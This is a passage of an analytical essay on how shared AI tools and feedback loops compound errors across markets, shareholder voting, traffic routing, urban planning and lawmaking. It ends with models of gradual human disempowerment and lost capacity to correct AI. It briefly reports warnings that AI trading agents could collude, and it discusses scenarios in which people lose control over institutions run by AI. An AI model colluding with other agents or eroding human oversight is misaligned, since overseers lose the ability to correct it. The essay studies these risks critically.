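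*Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different LLMs behave very differently in a simulated asset market, and suggests that earlier experiments may have looked calm because they included too few kinds of agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (November 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes simulations in which LLM investors talked themselves into bubbles, and tests in which models copied analysts' ratings they were shown. It found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live markets, although standard measures exist. Without such studies, laboratory results show only what LLMs are capable of, and their effect on real prices remains unknown.

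### What central banks say

Central banks have become more worried about these risks during 2026. In April the Bank of England told members of parliament that it was using simulations to test the effects of AI, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It was replying to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of waiting to see what happened. In November, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported the Bank's warning that increasingly autonomous AI could make markets more volatile and cash harder to obtain under stress. The Bank had considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, also warned that trading agents could collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns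 AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB) has found that banks and asset managers can be exposed to the same risks through a few AI providers, even if they use the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also lists heavy reliance on a few providers as a threat to firms' operations.

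These warnings about what could happen combine two problems. One is an outage at a provider, which would deprive many banks of a tool at the same moment and be noticed immediately. The other is a model that consistently overrates a certain kind of borrower, which would lead many banks to make the same bad loans for years before anyone noticed. Only the second problem supports step 4. Banks can prepare for the first with backup systems, but a backup from another provider would help less with the second if both models had learned the same bias.

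How much money AI controls also matters. Few firms in the British survey gave their agents much autonomy, but the people who make the final decisions may still rely on the same AI-written research.

### Shareholder votes

Funds also vote on behalf of their investors at thousands of company meetings a year, on matters such as directors and executive pay. Few funds can study every proposal, so many have long relied on recommendations from two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using such firms for its US votes and use an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, to help it decide.

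Voting lacks the protection markets provide against shared errors, because nobody profits directly from voting against a mistaken majority. Suppose three funds with equal stakes decide a vote, and each has a 20% chance of judging the proposal wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three follow the same model and each is still wrong 20% of the time, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time.

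Moving from two advisers to many in-house tools could therefore improve votes, provided the tools are independent of each other. If most of them are thin layers on top of the same one or two LLMs, funds will still be relying on shared advice, and it will be harder to scrutinise, because companies and journalists can read and criticise an adviser's published voting policy but not a model's unwritten tendencies.

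### Combining models, and trying new things

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply to worries about accuracy is that a shared model can be built by combining many separate ones. Each independent model contains some information that the others lack, and a combined model can use all of it in every decision. In their simulations, with 1,000 candidates, averaging the separate models' scores led to better hires than letting each employer use its own model, and both did better than relying on a single ordinary model.

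In the venture capital example, this would mean merging the analysts' rankings with the algorithm's. Once a good shared ranking exists, however, each fund can save money by dismissing its own analysts, which leaves the combined model with less independent information. Hedden and Raghavan accept that combining models may not be practical, but they expect competition to help, since a fund can profit from finding something the shared model has missed.

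They think the best objection to monoculture is that it discourages people from trying new things. They simulated people choosing in turn between two options, with each person picking whichever had given better results so far. When everyone could see all the earlier results, people sometimes permanently abandoned the better option because it had some bad luck early on. Splitting people into groups that didn't share results with each other made this less likely, because some groups kept trying the unlucky option.

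If investment funds all rely on the same model and it gives a low score to start-ups in some unusual field, no fund backs them, so they never produce the results that would show the score was wrong. Developers can design a model to try uncertain options on purpose, but the fund that makes the first risky investment bears the cost, while every other fund learns from the result.

Even so, investment has some protection against shared errors, because a fund that backs an overlooked company and turns out to be right keeps much of the profit. But a hospital that finds a flaw in a widely used risk score has to pay for the investigation, while most of the benefit goes to patients elsewhere. A court that keeps its own way of assessing evidence when every other court uses the same software gets no reward for doing so. If the evidence on funds is inconclusive, that is no reason to be less concerned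 about institutions such as hospitals and courts.

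## How decisions in one domain become inputs to another

The second half of step 4 is that one institution's decisions shape the data that others use. A court, a bank and a hospital may use unrelated tools and still compound each other's errors, if each tool learns from records that the others' decisions helped to create. This effect is probably hardest to show in city planning, because a new road or a closed fire station affects other institutions slowly, by changing where people live and what their homes are worth, and both of those also depend on many other things.

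### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. It gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The extra interest then makes default more likely.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk. If the bank predicts that 10% will default, 15% do. When it retrains its model on the new data, it predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With more rounds, the prediction and the outcome both approach 20%.

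The model is now performatively stable, meaning it makes the best possible predictions for the data its own use produces, so retraining doesn't change it. An auditor who compared its predictions with the outcomes would find no error, even though half of the defaults happen only because of the interest the bank charges. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that the data a stable model induces cannot refute it.

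A stable model need not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ), when the data Z come from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on the model with those settings, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The best model by this standard has the lowest PR. Retraining doesn't minimise PR, because it compares all the alternatives on data that the current model produced, and each alternative would have produced different data.

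*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that retraining can even lead to the worst possible model. In one version of its example, the model's parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining treats the last outcome as fixed and sets θ equal to it, because θ = z minimises the loss for a fixed z. This multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ approaches 0. But when the model's effect on the outcome is included, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0.

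This example is artificial. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the loss, stable models are close to the best ones when the model affects the data only weakly. Miller and colleagues reply that in many settings this guarantee is too loose to be useful.

Even the model with the lowest performative risk may be bad for the people it describes. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, predicting heads more strongly makes a coin more likely to land heads. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% when the model predicts 50%, and rises by one percentage point for every five points the prediction rises. The stable prediction is 62.5%, which exactly matches the chance it produces. Yet a prediction of about 67% has a lower average squared error, even though it overstates the resulting chance of 63%, because it makes the coin easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy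 would have a similar reason to make its risky customers' defaults more certain.

Performative predictions can also do good. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, a doctor who predicts an illness in time hopes to prevent it.

Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that when several institutions predict the same thing, their models can converge if each one updates cautiously, but faster updating can cause instability and even chaos. A bank would not discover this instability by testing its model alone.

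### Braess's paradox

In road traffic, good individual advice can mislead a planner. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down.

In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. Drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

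The city then opens a free link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End uses only the narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 take this route, and the journey now lasts 4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, which would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

A navigation app could correctly send every driver in a city down the same road if it were the fastest route available to each of them. An engineer who counted the cars would see heavy use, which would look like proof that the city needed the road. If planning software treated that count as demand, it might recommend building another road like it.

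The link could help slightly if only 500 drivers used it. They would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7. But each of the 3,500 would save time by switching, so this arrangement would last only if someone restricted use of the link. New roads often help, and the paradox requires a particular layout. But traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed a major expressway.

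### Where navigation apps send the traffic

Navigation apps change which roads people use, but studies disagree about how. In *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022), Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane simulated a day of 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. When every driver could reroute around congestion, total delay fell, and rerouted trips were 16 minutes shorter on average. Much of the traffic that left the highways and main roads moved onto neighbourhood streets.

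In the simulation, rerouting put more cars on about 7,000 km of local roads. Three-quarters of that length gained fewer than six cars in the morning peak, which residents would hardly notice, but 110 km became newly congested. The comparison probably overstates the apps' benefits, because simulated drivers without rerouting took the route that would be shortest on empty roads, whereas real commuters know where the jams are.

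*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) found the same kind of shift in a model of the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles. As more drivers used apps, more of them left the freeway for parallel streets with traffic lights and stop signs, until all the routes took equally long. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes towns where this has happened, damaging small roads and creating new dangers for pedestrians. Mayors wanted the apps to suggest only main roads, but few people outside the companies know how the apps choose routes.

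In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in Florence, Milan and Rome. They collected routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services and simulated the effect of more drivers following them. At full adoption, drivers used up to 14% fewer road segments, and traffic moved towards highways and major roads. These roads make up about 6% of the network, and their share of emissions in Milan rose from 10% to 26%.

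The studies may disagree because their methods differ. In Chan and colleagues' study, drivers changed route mid-trip to avoid jams, whereas Cornacchia and colleagues used routes based on typical traffic. An app that does both could fill the main roads first and then send the overflow down side streets.

Cornacchia and colleagues also found that giving each tool a better objective may not be enough. In heavy traffic, navigation services cut emissions while few drivers used them, but the benefit usually faded once adoption passed 60–80%. In Rome, heavy use of some services increased emissions by up to 9%. TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for each trip's fuel use, followed much the same pattern.

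Coordination seems to work better. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports an experiment in which Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments in each of ten US cities. Google switched the rerouting on and off on alternate days for six months. The rerouting altered fewer than 2% of trips, and speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments but only about 0.35% across all the affected roads. Both authors work for Google, but alternating the days makes the result fairly convincing. The result also means that a company can decide which streets carry a city's traffic, a decision planners used to make.

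All these studies stop at the traffic. None of them tested whether planning offices then mistake the diverted traffic for demand.

### The model behind New York's fire station closures

An older and much more serious case of a planning model with a disputed proxy comes from New York City. In 1968 the city set up a joint institute with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had mostly worked for the US military. Fire alarms had nearly doubled in five years, and some fire companies were answering almost one an hour, day and night.

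Green and Kolesar (2004) give an insider's account in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, since Kolesar was on the RAND team. They call response time the "key proxy" for the fire department's performance. The team found that the average distance to a fire is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of available companies in an area. By this rule, closing one of four companies lengthens the average journey by about 15%, while closing one of sixteen lengthens it by about 3%.

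The rule therefore makes closures look least harmful where firehouses stand close together. A document on the website of the fire officers' union, UFOA, describes the researchers looking for areas with response times good enough that the city could close a company and still match other areas with the same level of hazard. But some poor districts had many companies because they had many fires, and a district could look well served on the map while all its engines were out. RAND knew this, and its *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) took account of how often alarms came in and how long each one kept a company busy. The later model for choosing firehouse sites used static response times, which don't account for engines already at a fire.

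The researchers also knew that response time was only a proxy. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed using internal measures such as response time in place of the city's wider aims. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) used data on 115,000 building fires to examine how damage varied with the distance firefighters travelled, but it appeared five years after the first closures.

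In November 1972, New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. More cuts followed during the city's budget crisis, and by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations. Green and Kolesar say that politics also influenced the choices. When the firefighters' union and residents sued, the analysis behind the closures helped the city win.

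People still disagree about what the closures did. Wallace and Wallace (2017) argue in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* that the closures set off an epidemic of building fires and abandonment in poor neighbourhoods, which then damaged public health. Joe Flood's book *The Fires* also blames RAND's advice, according to Halbur's summary in *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires* (2010). The RAND team rejected the Wallaces' criticism in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), and Wolfe, in *The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, accuses Flood of making false or misleading claims.

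The closures can't have started the fires, because by the Wallaces' own account fires and abandonment were already spreading together by 1969. The cuts may still have made things much worse in the places that lost a fire company. According to The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, a newer book, Bench Ansfield's *Born in Flames*, mainly blames landlords and the insurance market. A review of that book in Social Policy suggests how the explanations could fit together. Landlords burned buildings they had insured for far more than the market price, and prices had fallen partly because public services had declined.

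In New York, fire alarm records also became evidence for advice on race policy. Wallace and Wallace describe how the institute sent fire-alarm data to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon. In a 1970 memo, Moynihan treated the alarms as a sign of "social pathology" in Black neighbourhoods and recommended a period of "benign neglect" on race. But the alarm counts included false alarms, rubbish fires and other emergencies.

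At about the same time, city planners made what looks like a performative prediction. In their 1969 master plan, they expected residents to vacate at least two-thirds of the homes in a South Bronx district within five years. They therefore marked the area for industry, partly to stop owners from repairing or replacing burned-out tenements one by one.

### AI in planning offices

All of this was possible without AI, but planners and residents now have much stronger tools. In April 2025 California's governor announced that Los Angeles would use Archistar's software to check whether plans for rebuilding after that year's wildfires met local codes. The British government's Extract tool, announced in June 2025, turns old planning maps and documents into digital data. If it misreads a boundary, every later tool that relies on the data will use the wrong boundary.

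Residents can automate their side too. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that finds grounds for opposing a planning application and drafts the objection for £45. This could help people who can't afford a planning consultant. It also makes the number of objections a worse measure of how much residents mind, and a council that receives hundreds of long letters may need AI to summarise them. That would resemble the contest between hospitals and insurers over billing.

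Researchers have also designed neighbourhoods using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. Zheng and colleagues trained a model to lay out land uses and roads (*Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Its plans beat those of human designers on measures such as access to services and green space. These are sensible proxies, but they leave out, for example, whether neighbours know each other or whether current residents could afford to stay. So far this is research, and a human planner can reject any layout.

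### A chain across the domains

Suppose a planning model forecasts that a district will shrink, so the city stops investing in it and land values fall. An investment model marks the district as risky, and lenders withdraw. Some residents move away, and the local clinic closes. Hospital software that predicts need from past spending, like the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, now underestimates the needs of the people who stayed, because they see doctors less often. Those who moved miss letters about court hearings, and a bail tool counts each missed hearing as a sign of unreliability. The planning model then uses the lower population to forecast further decline.

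The table marks how much of this anyone has observed.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A planning model leads a city to cut services | Observed, with older models | RAND says New York based changes to its fire companies partly on its analysis |
| Weaker services lower land values | Observed, but of unknown size | Social Policy names declining services as one of several causes in the Bronx |
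| An investment model reacts, and lenders withdraw | Conjectured | Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar mechanism for loans but don't measure it |
| Residents' health and health records change | Conjectured | Wallace and Wallace argue for a link from fire cuts to public health, which others dispute |
| Court data change | Conjectured | The reasoning above |
| The new data lower the next planning forecast | Conjectured for AI tools | New York's 1969 plan is a human example |

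A change also tends to shrink as it passes along a long chain. If each of the six links passed on half of the change, less than 2% of it would return to the planning model. When a fraction g of a change comes back each time round, the total change is the original multiplied by 1/(1 − g). With g at 0.02, the loop adds about 2%. In the loan example g was 0.5, which doubled the default rate. If g reached 1, the change would keep growing until something else stopped it.

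Short feedback loops within one domain are therefore a more immediate concern than long ones that pass through several. A bank whose interest rates cause defaults, or an app whose routes cause traffic jams, can affect its own data much more than a planning office is likely to affect a court's. The second half of step 4 is still mostly conjecture across domains.

### The economy, culture and the state

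Kulveit and colleagues believe that domains reinforce each other for a broader reason. In their account, money, laws and ideas carry influence between institutions as well as data. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned with their wishes explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
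3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on each other, so drift in one can worsen drift in another.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

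The fifth claim matters most for step 4. The systems can check each other, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also transmit harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

They also argue that using one system to repair another can shift the problem to the first. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed their taxes. A government that paid its citizens instead would need them less and have more power over them. States that live on oil revenue are some evidence for this, since they often depend less on their citizens' consent.

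Finally, they expect the pressure to adopt AI to act on each system separately. Companies want profits, states want to keep up with rival states, and individuals want useful or pleasant tools. If all the systems are moving the same way, there may be no healthy one left to correct the rest.

These are arguments from history and incentives, and the paper doesn't estimate how strong any of the connections are. If systems influence each other regardless of human values, that influence can also spread corrections as easily as harm. For example, scientists and governments eventually turned much of the public against smoking. Kulveit and colleagues would say that this worked because people still staffed the institutions involved, so much of their case depends on whether societies keep the power to correct mistakes.

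### When errors would cancel

Institutions could also make opposite mistakes. If a planning model overestimates the demand for homes in a district and a bank's model underestimates it, the district might end up with about the right number. If the bank's reaction sends back half of the planner's error with the opposite sign, g in the formula for loops is −0.5, and the error shrinks to two-thirds of its original size.

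Prices often work this way. When a district becomes cheap enough, some investors buy there. Congestion often works this way too, since a jam on a side street makes an app send the next drivers elsewhere. But if the reaction is too strong or too late, the error can swing back and forth, as when every app sends its drivers to the same empty road.

Reactions like these cancel errors only if both institutions affect the same quantity. A court that detains too many people does not correct a hospital that treats too few. Even within one domain, a total can be correct while individuals are harmed. If hospitals perform 100 useless operations and insurers refuse 100 useful ones, the number of operations is correct, but 200 patients have received the wrong care.

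Whether errors cancel out also depends on how a tool treats the results of someone else's decision. An investor who knows that property in a district is cheap because of a bad forecast can profit by buying. A lending model given only the low price may treat it as a fact about the district and add to the decline. Errors are therefore more likely to cancel out when someone can trace where the data came from and gains by correcting them.

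Errors in different domains may also fall on the same people even when neither decision is an input to the other. Someone who rarely sees a doctor, never appeals against a decision and doesn't answer planning consultations leaves few records. A hospital's tool could then underestimate how ill that person is, while a planning tool underestimates the need for a bus on their street. Both errors come from the same lack of records, so adding more institutions that rely on such records would not average them out.

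## What happens when rule-making is delegated too

Step 5 of the argument is that a society's usual means of noticing and correcting a wrong objective weaken. Legislation is the hard case because it is one of those means. When hospitals or courts use a bad tool, lawmakers can change the rules for all of them at once. If lawmakers and regulators also rely on AI tools, they may become worse at correcting other institutions' mistakes.

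### The five stages of correction

To correct a wrong objective, people have to notice a harm, attribute it to its cause, agree on a change, enact the change and enforce it. Doctors and patients soon noticed delays under Medicare's WISeR pilot. Critics have found it harder to establish whether the payment scheme causes wrongful denials, because CMS has released so little data. Some senators agreed on repeal, but their motion failed.

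AI didn't defeat that motion. Correction often fails for ordinary political reasons, so step 5 needs evidence that AI makes correction slower or less likely.

Small losses at each stage can add up. If each of the five stages has a 90% chance of succeeding in a given year, people have a 59% chance of completing them all. If the chance at each stage falls to 80%, the overall chance falls to 33%. But if people try again each year, the chance that the harm remains after five independent attempts is about 1% in the first case and 14% in the second. A lower chance of success at each stage therefore mostly delays correction, unless that chance keeps falling.

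AI tools have now entered every stage of rule-making. At the first stage, they can bury useful information. Wilkinson (2026), in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, reports that AI-generated answers have overwhelmed US agencies that ask companies for market research. AI-generated complaints about harm could similarly hide a genuine warning.

Journalists and campaigners rely on public records to trace harms to official decisions. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a Washington Post investigation into US agencies' growing use of AI to black out parts of these records before release. A tool that hides too much would make harms harder to trace, though a good one could get records to journalists and campaigners sooner.

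Some uses of AI may leave no record. According to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026), the US National Archives has advised agencies that they need not keep records of AI used for "personal convenience". This is harmless if it covers only tidying up notes, but if officials also apply it to asking an LLM which of two policies is better, nobody could later find out that the LLM had influenced the choice.

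AI tools write public comments and draft rules at the third and fourth stages. At the fifth, companies like those in WISeR use AI to apply the rules to individual cases.

### Why legislation is different

Lawmakers set or limit the objectives in the other four domains. They decide what a court may consider when granting bail, what a fund must disclose, what a planning office must weigh, and how Medicare pays the companies that review treatments. Voters can remove lawmakers, and in many countries courts can strike down their laws, but neither can simply write a better law.

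*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes that people should decide the purposes and acceptable risks of groups of AI agents, and let the agents work out how to pursue those purposes. This division is hard to apply to lawmaking, because much of lawmaking is choosing purposes. Suppose a government asks an AI tool to make a housing law clearer, and the tool replaces "a reasonable rent" with a formula. The formula is easier to apply, but by choosing it the tool has also set how much tenants pay.

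### The UAE's drafting system

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to draft and revise its laws with AI. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office was to propose regular changes and produce legislation up to 70% faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*.

The government set out a fuller plan in a white paper in January 2026. Presight (2026), an AI company, says it worked on the paper with the Cabinet's secretariat and the consultancy PwC. PwC is also helping to design the system, according to the government website UAE Legislation. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* describes a live digital copy of the country's legislation and case law. AI would search it for gaps and conflicts, draft new laws within limits people set, and track each law's effects against defined metrics.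 The white paper ranks coherence and clarity above speed.

The government is still developing the system. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported on 20 November that the government hopes to open it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, and that specialists would review the drafts. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, repeated the 70% target but also wanted to judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life. That is a much better objective than speed, though much harder to measure. In January she had said that authority "must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

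A decree-law reported on 8 December turns part of that promise into a legal limit. It lets federal bodies use AI to make decisions but not to exercise their discretionary powers, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*. If AI plays a material role in a decision, the body must tell the people legally affected, who keep their rights to object and appeal. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) adds that AI-generated decisions and recommendations need human review.

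Deciding what a law should contain is surely discretionary, so AI could only recommend a text. But if specialists approved nearly every recommendation, they would in practice have delegated the drafting to AI. They would also be the main check on the text, because the Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, can advise on bills but cannot block them.

### Drafting and cutting rules in US agencies

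In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini, an LLM, to draft regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea for a rule to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," Zerzan told colleagues, according to meeting notes. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing, but the sample it produced seemed to lack the text of the actual regulation. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

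The department has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The remaining staff are supposed to catch Gemini's errors. A wrong figure is fairly easy to catch, but only someone who knows the subject well will notice that a draft leaves out a danger.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, proposed in 2025 to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the administration as turning to AI to do more with fewer staff. The number of rules removed is an especially poor proxy. A tool scores the same for deleting an obsolete form as for deleting a limit on pipeline pressure, even though the pressure limit prevents accidents. That benefit goes unseen because the accidents don't happen.

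US agencies that use AI to write rules still normally have to invite comments, respond to the important ones and give reasons, whether they are making a rule or repealing one. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials also warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). This is some evidence against step 5, since the risk of losing in court gives agencies a reason to keep people who understand their rules.

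### Public comments and parliaments

Opponents of a rule can use AI too. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the regulator had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. When staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they had not written the comments. The rules also had many ordinary opponents, so the comments may not have decided the vote, but they made it harder for board members to know what residents wanted.

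Elected members can also use AI without telling each other. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, then learned that ChatGPT had written it at one councillor's request. The other councillors could have objected, but they didn't know they had an unusual reason to read the text closely.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in 2024. The guidelines emphasise human oversight and advise parliaments to begin with less risky uses. They are voluntary, and they can't ensure that members have time to read what they vote on.

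| Case | Who chose the objective | What it measures | Who can refuse the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE drafting system | The government, with advice from companies | Speed, and later a law's effects on chosen metrics | Legal specialists and the country's rulers |
| US Department of Transportation | The department's leaders | Days from idea to draft | Department staff, the White House and the courts |
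| DOGE's plan | DOGE | Share of rules removed | Agency lawyers and the courts |
| Los Angeles comments | Opponents of the rules | Probably the number of comments sent | Nobody, though the board can give comments less weight |
| Parliaments' guidelines | Parliaments' own organisation | No single quantity | Elected members |

### A model of lost capacity

People can have the right to refuse a draft but lack the ability to judge it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how people might lose that ability after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower but more serious risks. In Sahoo's account, attention-seeking media make crises more prominent, institutions hand decisions to AI so they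 can react quickly, and officials gradually lose the ability to challenge what the AI recommends.

The model has two main equations:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αU(t))

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

C(t) is people's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year t. D(t) is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U(t) is 1 if that capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. S(t) measures how much AI amplifies attention to crises. Under the function f, institutions delegate more when crises are more prominent or capacity is lower.

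Sahoo sets δ, the loss from delegation, at 8% a year and α, the loss from disuse, at 9%. An institution that delegates everything then loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. Half is gone in less than four years, and only 3.5% is left after 18. Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15–20 years at these rates. This takes 40–50 years if δ is 3% and α is 2%, and 8–12 years if both are 15%.

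All three scenarios end the same way because the first equation guarantees it. Nothing in that equation can raise capacity, C, which stays level only if an institution delegates nothing and keeps its capacity in use. Sahoo considers the result robust because the scenarios agree, but changing the rates only changes how fast capacity falls and can't test whether it could recover.

Actual institutions hire and train people. If training restored a fraction r of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at r/(r + 0.17) of its original level, even with the full 17% loss. If r were also 17%, it would settle at half. Whether half is enough depends on the threshold for irreversibility, which the equations don't determine. The model assumes that institutions won't pay for such training. Sahoo argues that they won't because it would compete with cheaper AI, which may be true.

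The evidence for the two rates is also weak. Sahoo cites a finding that people's ability to correct an AI falls by 10–15% a month, then uses it to support a similar loss per year. A loss of 10–15% a month compounds to about 72–86% a year. One source cited for the loss of unused skills is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* and is about remembering words for seconds.

Sahoo tests the model on the US budget, where spending classed as preventive fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo puts these sums at about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Falling budgets also wouldn't show that delegating to AI reduces people's skills. The model is best read as a precise statement of a worry rather than a forecast of when it will come true.

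Some of Sahoo's practical suggestions are sensible anyway. Governments could protect the budgets of bodies that prevent problems, and reserve some important decisions for human deliberation so that officials stay in practice. Sahoo also warns that a formal channel for objections can reassure people even when almost no objections succeed. A useful way to test any right to refuse is to measure how often people use it and how often they succeed.

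### Low influence and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate two quantities that Sahoo's model tends to merge. The first, H, is how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The second is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given some hazardous process F:

Q = P(no permanent loss | F)

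H can be low while Q is high. A parliament might let an AI system run its tax code for five years and change almost none of its rules, yet keep trained drafters, full records and a law that ends the arrangement unless members renew it. Conversely, a parliament might amend most AI drafts today but no longer train drafters, leaving nobody to replace the current ones when they retire.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover influence by a certain date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Proving that would require explaining why people have no realistic way to regain influence. Perhaps nobody could run the institution without the tool, for instance, and those who control the tool could block any change.

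None of the cases from the UAE, the United States or Brazil comes close to this. The UAE hasn't opened its system, and US courts can still overturn rules. Step 5 requires only that correction weaken, which is plausible where agencies lose experienced staff or keep fewer records. But nobody has measured whether societies now correct mistakes more slowly than before these tools. A permanent loss would also require other routes to correction, such as public pressure or economic power, to fail, so the mutual reinforcement that Kulveit and colleagues describe between economy, culture and state matters here.

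### How AI could strengthen correction

AI could also improve every stage of correction. Few legislatures have the staff to reread all their old laws, so contradictions and obsolete rules can survive for decades. A system like the one the UAE plans could find many of these and show whether a law is having its intended effect. It might reveal a bad objective in months instead of years, if its metrics measure the harm.

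Consultation could improve as well. An LLM can read 20,000 comments, group the near-copies and pick out the few that contain new facts. US agencies already used AI to categorise comments before the present push to have it draft rules. AI may also help people agree. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI mediator read group members' opinions and write statements of their common ground. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups became less divided. Citizens' panels could use such a tool without giving it the final decision.

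Cheaper bargaining might remove the need for some laws. Suppose night deliveries earn a depot £50,000 a year and cost each of 1,000 neighbours £80 in lost sleep, or £80,000 in total. The neighbours could pay the depot £60,000 to stop, and both sides would gain. But if negotiating costs each neighbour £40, the total of £40,000 is more than the £30,000 the two sides would gain from a deal. AI agents that negotiated for £2 per neighbour would make the deal worthwhile.

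Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that bargains like this also need well-defined rights. Lawmakers must decide whether the neighbours have to pay for quiet or the depot has to pay for making noise. Bargaining also gives more weight to people with more money.

### Why a good outcome may not be enough

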